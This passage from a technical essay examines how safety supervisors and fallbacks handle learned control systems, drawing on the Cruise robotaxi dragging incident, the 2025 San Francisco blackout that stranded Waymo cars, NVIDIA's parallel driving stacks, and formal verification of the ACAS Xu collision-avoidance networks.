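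The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and included Exponent's report in a public filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and large parts of the public version are redacted. The filing also contains a legal investigation by a law firm whose clients, as Smith (2024) points out, included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the timelines from the two investigations and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

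### The collision

The taxi, which had nobody on board, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her in front of the taxi.

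| Seconds before or after the taxi hit her | What happened | What the taxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hit her in the next lane | Held the taxi at about 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She landed in the taxi's lane | Let the speed rise slightly |
| 0.3 before | She lay in the taxi's path | Classified her correctly for the last time |
| 0.25 before | The taxi reached 19.1 mph | Detected "occupied space" and ordered braking |
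| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 after | The taxi stopped with her underneath | Found its position unacceptable |
| 1.83 after | The taxi moved off, dragging her | Began to pull over |
| 5.8 after | One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others | Detected a malfunction and ordered a stop |
| 8.8 after | The taxi stopped for good | |

According to Koopman, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She cleared the lane in time, but the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, and it checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own.

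Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that, which suggests that the taxi could have avoided her if it had reacted to the first collision. The summary of Exponent's report, however, suggests that the taxi might have hit her even then. A human driver would probably have been too slow. Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second after that to stop.

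### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi's collision software chose its response in several steps:

1. It detected that something had hit the taxi.
2. It decided whether the object was a large one, such as a vehicle, or a person. Anything it could not classify counted as a person, so losing track of what she was made no difference here.
3. It looked up the object's last tracked position to work out which part of the taxi had been involved. The lidars used for tracking had a view only of her raised leg, and the track placed her beside the taxi.
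4. It therefore recorded a side impact, which it ranked as less serious than a frontal one. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software told the taxi to pull over in the outermost lane.
5. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place. The software rejected the position and drove on.

Pulling over was supposed to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

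A camera on the taxi's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the taxi but did not classify or track them.

A much simpler check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's movement, so the left rear wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the taxi, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This check needed no information about the street, but it didn't act until four seconds after the taxi began to move.

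### A false position and a risky rule

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It identified the false side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. The same rule would have kept the taxi still if the impact location had been correct, and a correct map would probably have kept it still too.

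Koopman also blames the rule for allowing the taxi to set off by itself a twentieth of a second after it stopped, although the software presumed that the taxi had hit a person. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been under pressure to keep its taxis from blocking traffic, and he recommends a brief wait for remote help after any collision.

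His criticism is persuasive because a rule for what a car does after a collision has to work when information is poor. An impact can throw a person somewhere unexpected, and a car's sensors have blind areas close to its body and underneath it. If the taxi had waited, the false position would have caused no further harm.

Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact as an "insane hypothetical". By contrast, Garman's review before Apollo 11 covered even the alarms that were supposed to be impossible, and two of those alarms occurred during the mission.

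### What became of Cruise

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, after regulators complained that the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes Cruise's statement that the updated software would have kept the taxi still. GM (2024) announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding robotaxis. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had gone out of business and no version of its driving system was operating on public roads.

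Haq (2026) writes in *Building the driver of the future* that GM brought Cruise's engineering organisation in-house. That organisation's work is now part of the foundation for a system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road, due in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. The Next Web's *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too* reports that the system will use lidar, radar and cameras, and that GM has rehired about 100 former Cruise employees. Compton (2026) writes in *GM expands ‘eyes-off’ autonomous driving plans to pickups and SUVs* that GM plans to extend the system to those vehicles. GM does not appear to have announced whether the new cars will use any of Cruise's collision software.

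### Wrong distances and missing objects

In the Simplex braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second had to start braking when an obstacle was about 42.8 metres away. Suppose its perception software can overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres. At a measured distance of 42.8 metres, the obstacle may be only 37.8 metres away, and if the car starts braking then, it will hit the obstacle at 4.7 metres per second, or 17 kilometres per hour. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at a measured distance of 47.8 metres, which is only a quarter of a second earlier at this speed.

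If the software never detects the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to compare with either figure, so it lets the learned controller keep driving, even with a larger safety margin.

The Cruise taxi's software made a different mistake. It located the pedestrian at the side of the taxi when she was in front of it. The error mattered because a different rule applied at the side. An engineer who had allowed only for errors in distance ahead would not have caught it.

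Accurate perception can also come too late to prevent a collision. The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane at almost exactly the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact. The Simplex proof relies on the monitor's predictions, and another driver can make those predictions wrong by knocking a person into the car's path. To keep a safe distance in such cases, the supervisor would have to predict collisions between other road users as well as its own car's path.

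### Common-cause failure in perception

If a driving network and its supervisor both use the same list of detected objects, one perception error can cause both to fail, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the network may drive towards her, and the supervisor will allow it. The supervisor can still catch a bad decision based on a correct list, such as a command to accelerate towards a detected pedestrian.

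Cruise's collision software was a safety function, but it took the pedestrian's position from the tracking software that had already failed to follow her. Apollo's abort computer had a similar weakness because it copied its starting position from the main computer.

Some invented figures show how much independence matters. Suppose the perception software misses one pedestrian in 100,000:

| Supervisor | Pedestrians that both systems miss |
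|---|---|
| Uses the same list of objects | 1 in 100,000 |
| Has its own perception, which misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians that the first system misses | 1 in 1 million |
| Has its own perception, which independently misses 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The middle row is more realistic than the last, because darkness, heavy rain or an unusual posture can make a person hard for both systems to detect. A second system would still be a large improvement, but engineers would overestimate that improvement a hundredfold if they assumed the two systems fail independently.

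Separate sensors can reduce the overlap, especially if they work in different ways. Radar, for example, does not need daylight. But the supervisor has to use the extra information. The Cruise taxi's camera had a view of the pedestrian's legs, while its collision software relied on tracks from the lidars.

A simple occupancy check tests whether anything is in the space ahead, so it does not need to recognise a person. Such a check made the Cruise taxi brake after the taxi's classification of the pedestrian had become unreliable, but too late to reduce its speed by more than half a mile per hour before the impact. The check also could not predict that someone in the next lane was about to land in front of the taxi. Because an occupancy check does not identify what it has found, it may brake for a drifting plastic bag.

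Error bounds address uncertain measurements. Zheng and colleagues propose giving each learned component a "contract" that states the conditions it needs and how accurate its output should be. Engineers can estimate this accuracy statistically. If they compared 1,000 measured distances with the true ones and found that the software overestimated by more than 5 metres in only 10 cases, they could expect the 5-metre bound to hold about 99 per cent of the time in similar conditions. It might not hold in unfamiliar conditions, and one failure in 100 is far too many for a calculation that treats the bound as certain. The bound also covers only objects the software has detected.

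Zheng and colleagues want the component to report "unknown" when the conditions in the contract no longer hold. If Cruise's tracking software had marked the pedestrian's position as unknown, the collision software could have ordered an emergency stop as a precaution. Designers would still have to decide how much uncertainty justifies a stop.

### Learned and conventional driving systems side by side

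Some newer cars run two complete driving systems in parallel. The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies one such design, DRIVE AV, for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to NVIDIA's product page, DRIVE AV runs an end-to-end system alongside a safety-certified system for perception and planning. In the end-to-end system, one large learned model turns sensor data into a planned path. This system uses Alpamayo, a model that combines images, language and driving actions.

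NVIDIA says in its announcement of the CLA system that the learned system does the core driving, while the "classical" one adds redundancy and safety limits. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same arrangement in a larger Mercedes designed to support future robotaxi and chauffeur services.

The clearest public evidence about which system prevails is a diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) for Halos, the company's safety system. The diagram shows a learned model and a modular system, which has separate software for perception, prediction and planning. It also shows safety guardrails and checks for anomalies and uncertainty. The software that controls the car receives either a "Validated E2E Plan" (end-to-end) or a "Fallback Plan". This suggests that, essentially as in the Simplex design, the car follows the learned model's plan if it passes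 the checks and the modular system's plan otherwise.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) gives a different account, based on a demonstration by NVIDIA vice president Sarah Tariq. It reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, which is usually the learned system's. This comparison could go wrong if one system missed a pedestrian, because its smooth path might score better than the other system's sudden stop. The diagram is better evidence because it comes from the manufacturer and a news report may simplify a demonstration. However, the diagram appears in a sales document and is not a full technical specification.

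NVIDIA does not appear to have published how the car resolves a disagreement about whether an object exists, what limits the guardrails enforce, or how often the fallback takes over. The NVIDIA brief advertises more than 22,000 safety monitors across the platform, but the number alone doesn't show what they can detect.

It is also unclear how independent the two systems are. RoboHorizon reports that both ran on a single chip in the demonstration car, which had no lidar. NVIDIA's safety report says the older, modular approach to self-driving uses multiple deep neural networks to refine perception. The "classical" system may therefore also rely on learned perception, even if its planning rules are conventional. Two different networks would make some different mistakes, but glare on a shared camera could affect both.

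NVIDIA makes broader claims about independence for its robotaxi technology. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes Alpamayo as working with "independent safety checks".

AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* adds that rule-based functions monitor the AI models and keep their behaviour within limits. Such rules can reject a path that runs into an object on the perception system's list, but they cannot restore an object missing from that list.

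NVIDIA is also exploring learned models that judge which anomalies are dangerous enough to require a fallback, according to its safety report. That would put machine learning inside the monitor, which the European space engineers' handbook advises against. A learned monitor might recognise unusual scenes that no engineer had written a rule for, but engineers would have to establish when they could trust it.

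The driver of a CLA must still watch the road, and can do so without relying on the car's cameras or software. A robotaxi has no driver to provide this protection.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Some developers rely mainly on end-to-end learning, the best known being Tesla and the British company Wayve. NVIDIA argues for this approach in its safety report on the grounds that a single model avoids overcomplicated chains of software and can respond to a scene as a whole.

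The Cruise collision gives this argument some support. The taxi's camera recorded the pedestrian's legs, but the collision software worked with a description of a small object at the side. An end-to-end model could in principle have used the camera images directly when deciding whether to move. Zheng and colleagues also warn that information can be lost at each boundary between components, but they conclude that engineers should make those boundaries explicit and check them.

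End-to-end learning also has difficulty with rare events. The training data might include no examples of a person under the car, so the model could respond wrongly even with the camera images. Its failures would also be harder to investigate. Exponent could trace the dragging to a false side impact and a map error because Cruise's software recorded these as separate results, whereas a single network might have left no such record.

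Another objection to supervisors is that needless interventions can hurt people. Suppose the car in the braking example brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, while another car follows 20 metres behind at the same speed. Exponent cites research finding that most drivers respond to an obvious hazard within 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes that long travels 30 metres before braking, and must then brake at about 6.7 m/s² to avoid a collision.

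Cruise's own record shows that unexpected braking is a real danger. NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) describes an investigation of 7,632 hard-braking events. The regulator counted these by measures such as the rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, so the total may include appropriate braking. The investigation found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled its software again in August 2024 because a car could brake unexpectedly after mispredicting the path of someone close behind or reacting to a false danger ahead.

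These crashes are evidence that badly judged braking is dangerous, but they do not show that a car is safer without a supervisor. The driving system itself commanded the braking, and a learned system can also brake for something that isn't there. Cruise's remedy included better perception and prediction, which would help a supervisor as much as a driving network.

The risks of intervening also depend on what the supervisor does. In the same investigation, NHTSA found that none of the vehicle immobilisations it reviewed led to a crash or injury, though it warned that the risk depended heavily on where the vehicle stopped. A supervisor needs strong evidence of danger to brake hard in moving traffic, but much weaker evidence is enough to keep a car where it is when it has just hit something and already stopped. However, many cars waiting at once can block a city's streets, as Waymo's did during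 the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

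## The 2025 San Francisco blackout and the limits of human help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Fortune quotes a resident who saw five of them crowding the junction outside his apartment. Some of the stopped taxis were in working order but waiting for a person to confirm that they could go.

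### The confirmation check

In a filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, however, the car first sends a request to the company's remote assistance staff, who check that it is safe and appropriate to proceed. Staff usually answer promptly, and the car stays where it is until they do.

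Waymo's remote staff do not steer or brake. They give advice, which the driving software can reject, according to Waymo's response to a Senate inquiry (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). There is therefore a human in the loop, but the car's software determines when to request help. Waymo does not appear to have published the criteria that trigger a request at one dark traffic signal and not at another.

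For a single car, the check makes sense because a wait of a few seconds is minor compared with the risk of killing someone by driving into a busy junction at the wrong moment. But the wait is that short only if somebody is free to answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage began, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

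### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo's filing gives the times of the company's decisions, and Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports the times of the outage. The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and from the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage began |
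| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reached the substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo began returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rose well above normal, and answers slowed |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers sent out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car then delayed by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine |
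| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive told the mayor that "all locations are clear" |

The cars handled the outage fairly well for the first few hours. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that problems increased as the outage continued into the evening. The surge in requests began around sunset, so poor light may have made some junctions harder to judge, although Waymo has not given this as a reason.

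### Stalled cars and waiting times

At a regulatory conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it.

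SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of long stops. The 829 cars averaged nearly two each.

The 1,593 long stops include cars caught in ordinary congestion, so not all of them happened at dark signals. Even if they all had, the cars would have crossed about 77 per cent of the 7,000 dark signals without a long stop.

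The public figures do not show how long the stops lasted. Waymo declined to tell the March hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The city's records give some idea of the effects:

- The city identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.
- In seven of them, a stalled Waymo car blocked public transport. One transit vehicle lost 41 minutes.
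- Waymo cars hindered the response to two fires, including the one at the substation, as well as delaying the ambulance.
- First responders moved at least four cars themselves. Waymo knew of two.

SFMTA believes these records leave out many incidents because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

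Dispatchers who needed a car moved had to call a Waymo hotline. Their 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it probably on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge that had delayed its replies to the cars. This was a common-cause failure, since the event that stranded the cars also overwhelmed the service for moving them.

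### How the backlog grew

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van or a closed lane, so their requests are spread out and a fairly small staff can handle them. During the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same reason to request help within the same few hours.

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes two minutes, so that together they can deal with five a minute. Cars normally send three a minute. A blackout raises this to seven, and the backlog grows by two cars every minute:

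| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 12 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 120 | 24 minutes |

If the surge lasted only that hour, requests would average about 3.2 a minute over the day, well within what the staff could handle. A company that planned its staffing from daily averages would not anticipate the problem.

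The backlog also outlasts the surge. Once requests fall back to three a minute, the staff can reduce the queue by only two cars a minute, so 120 waiting cars take another hour to clear. If the company had noticed the surge and stopped it after ten minutes, the queue would have cleared in another ten minutes. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars on their way to a depot could still come to dark signals, and some earlier requests may still have been in the queue.

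Congestion can also slow the staff. If each request took two and a half minutes, the same ten people could answer only four a minute. After an hour, 180 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 45 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

The order of the answers matters too. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line gets its answer last, the cars behind it stay stuck even after they get theirs. Smith suggests that such jams are hard to clear when a company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Five cars at one junction might also send separate requests about the same dark signal, when one answer could have served them all.

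Smith wrote before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he said that his possible causes were speculation. He suggested, for example, that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also suggested that there might have been more requests than Waymo could answer, which Waymo's later account supports.

### When waiting becomes the hazard

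Waiting was a good fallback for the InnoCube satellite, and it is usually acceptable for one robotaxi. But each stopped car takes up road space, and a designer who tests the fallback on one car at a time will not discover what happens when dozens stop in the same neighbourhood.

Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot communicate with remote staff in time. The report cites Waymo's letter for this claim, yet some Waymo cars stayed at junctions during the blackout. Their software may not have classed a slow answer as a lost connection. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not count as fully self-driving.

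### Comparison with Apollo 11

The Apollo 11 computer also received work faster than it could finish it, and each restart cleared the backlog. Clearing Waymo's queue the same way would have achieved little, because the cars would still have faced dark signals and sent their requests again. The Apollo overload likewise kept returning in the approach phase, so a lasting remedy has to reduce the incoming work.

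Apollo 11 and Waymo's cars had very different human help available. The mission had one crew, a ruling on the alarm that engineers had prepared in advance, a team of specialists in Houston, and a commander who could steer by hand. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That figure dates from February 2026, and Waymo does not appear to have said how many were working on the evening of the blackout. A robotaxi's passengers cannot drive it, so any car that remained stuck needed a retrieval crew or a first responder.

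Waymo could not give every car its own team of human controllers, but it could have prepared a ruling in advance, as Apollo's mission control did. One decision about how cars should treat dark traffic signals across a whole district would have replaced hundreds of separate decisions that evening.

### Management, staffing or too much caution

Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

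There had been a warning during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

Waymo told the hearing that it had held off cancelling trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. The electricity company had also been too optimistic about when power would return. These are fair reasons for continuing in the early afternoon, when most cars were still handling the outage, but they are less convincing for the 55 minutes between the surge in requests and the suspension.

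The company mainly replied to its critics that it had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". In saying this, it largely conceded Koopman's point, since it means the fleet had outgrown the procedure. The software also contributed to the problem, because it made the cars wait at the junction for an answer.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought letting the cars proceed without the human check could have resolved the jams.

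More staff would shorten the queue, but remote assistants can give wrong answers. Markey's report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected the advice but did not. The report also criticises Waymo for employing half its assistants overseas. Messages there take about 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 within the United States. That difference hardly mattered in the blackout, when people waited minutes for an answer.

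All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their cars need help in normal conditions, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge in requests the staff could handle.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it could respond sooner. It could also mark a region as blacked out and tell the cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. The company also told the March hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

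SFMTA wants regulators to go further and require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, with exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address.

No comparable power failure appears to have tested the changes since then, but other emergencies have stranded Waymo's cars. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large San Francisco park, where better handling of dark signals would not have helped them. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

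Waymo responded sooner when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). This was closer to what Koopman had recommended, but several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

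Two days later, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where people were directing traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The second fault could matter in another blackout, since police directed traffic at some junctions during the December 2025 blackout. A car that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop must also notice an officer signalling it to wait. If the car no longer asks for confirmation, no remote assistant will check whether it has noticed the officer.

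## Whether a learned controller can be specified

Some learned components do have a specification. In one well-studied case, engineers trained small neural networks to copy a table that already contained the answers. This is a counterexample to one objection to the Apollo comparison, which is that conventional software can check a component only against a specification and a learned component doesn't have one. The objection starts from the difficulty of writing rules for a task like driving. Waymo's engineers could write a rule for dark traffic signals, but they cannot write one for every situation on the road.

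### The ACAS Xu table and its networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), a committee of the US standards organisation RTCA developed it. Once a second, the system gives one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn.

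The original design used a table of scores. Its designers described an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft would be at about the same height, and the previous advisory. They divided each quantity into steps, which gave 120 million combinations. For each combination, an optimisation program scored the five advisories by weighing the risk of a collision against that of an unnecessary alert. The aircraft would look up the nearest combination and follow the advisory that scored best.

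The table held 600 million scores and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for existing certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a neural network trained to reproduce the scores. The training penalised an error more heavily if it could change which advisory scored best. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and his colleagues therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine time steps and five previous advisories. Only one had to run at a time, which made the networks slightly faster than the table.

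They compared the two designs in 10 million simulated encounters with imperfect sensors:

| Result | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| Probability of an alert | 67% | 65% |
| Probability of reversing the direction of a turn | 2.7% | 3.1% |

These networks had an unusually complete specification. Engineers could run them on all 120 million combinations and compare every answer with the table.

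The table was less useful between those combinations, where it reused the nearest score while the networks' scores changed smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near collision, so a departure from the table could be an improvement. The table was also a compromise between safety and avoiding needless alerts, so even a perfect copy would not have guaranteed that aircraft stayed apart.

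### Proving a property of a network

Testing can cover only some of the possible inputs, but a proof can cover a whole range of them. The ACAS Xu networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. A very small network might have two such units:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, 1 − x)
output = a + b
```

Suppose *x* can be anything from −1 to 2, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 3.

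1. Over the whole range, *a* is at most 2 and *b* is at most 2. The output is therefore at most 4, which is not good enough.
2. The engineer splits the range at zero. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 2, so the output is at most 2.
3. If *x* is zero or more, *a* is at most 2 and *b* is at most 1, so the output is at most 3.

The property therefore holds for every *x* in the range, including values that nobody has tested.

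Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that splits on a unit only when it cannot settle the question otherwise. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The paper also proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

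They checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Held for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Held for the one network checked |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left advisory | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated by the one network checked |
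| Intruder distant and much slower | Never give "clear of conflict" the worst score | Violated by 35 networks |

The engineers planned to retrain the network that broke the rule about weak left turns, because it also disagreed with the table. They judged the behaviour of the 35 networks in the other violation acceptable, because those networks had a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. In that case the required property was wrong. The proof method could find a conflict between a network and its specification, but people had to decide which one to correct.

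### Near collisions in closed loop

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks". Each property concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. Every turn changes the aircraft's position, which affects the next advisory. Engineers therefore have to analyse the network and the aircraft's motion together, an approach called closed-loop analysis.

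Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft at about the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and which advisories could have brought them together. They repeated this step until there were no possible earlier positions left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system would not yet have been active.

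To keep the number of cases manageable, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. Whenever they found a near collision, they replayed it without rounding. They also made the problem easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed.

They usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. The intruder's bearing had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a large jump in the networks' input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

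The networks were an early prototype, so the results do not show that a finished ACAS Xu has the same faults. The failures were also rare. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions in 1.5 million random encounters at the same height. They found fewer than one per ten million when the aircraft started at different heights, so random testing could easily have missed those.

The method could also prove safety under narrower conditions. With rounded inputs and the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that no near collision could occur at any of the one-second checks. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again.

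Julian and Kochenderfer built simpler networks inspired by the ACAS X family and proved them safe. They divided the possible encounters into small cells, found every advisory the networks could give in each cell and calculated where the aircraft might go next. For the networks that advised turns, this took 14.8 billion checks. With fixed speeds and intruders that flew straight, the aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

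The proofs no longer held when the assumptions changed slightly. If a pilot took three seconds to respond, the networks that advised climbs and descents could keep reversing their advice until a near collision became possible. Adding a rule that prevented a second reversal restored the proof, so a small piece of conventional software corrected a weakness in the networks. For the networks that advised turns, position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance prevented a proof.

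A more recent method separates the physics from the network. Earlier researchers had proved that a set of advisories was safe, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this kind of proof to check whether a network stays within the set. It found unsafe advisories in collision-avoidance networks even for intruder aircraft in level flight. A supervisor could use the same set of safe advisories in flight, although it would need accurate measurements of both aircraft.

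### Neural-network verification in 2026

Proof tools have become much faster. Reluplex took about ten days of computing for the checks it completed on the ten ACAS Xu properties, and it ran out of time on five other checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of under two minutes per check. The networks satisfied the property in 139 checks and violated it in 47.

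The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. One of the networks had 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. But size is only part of the difficulty, because proving a property for tiny changes to one image is much easier than proving it for every image.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, and an unfinished tool gave 955. The organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that other software can check, which would reduce the need to trust the tool.

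Verification can also help engineers build a supervisor. In one group of checks, a small network marked the states of a machine that were supposed to be safe. Verification tools had to prove that no marked state broke the safety rules and that the machine would never leave the marked states. These are the two properties of the recoverable set in a Simplex system. Three tools settled all 12 checks, and half the networks failed. All the machines were simple, with two to six quantities describing their state.

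### A pedestrian detector

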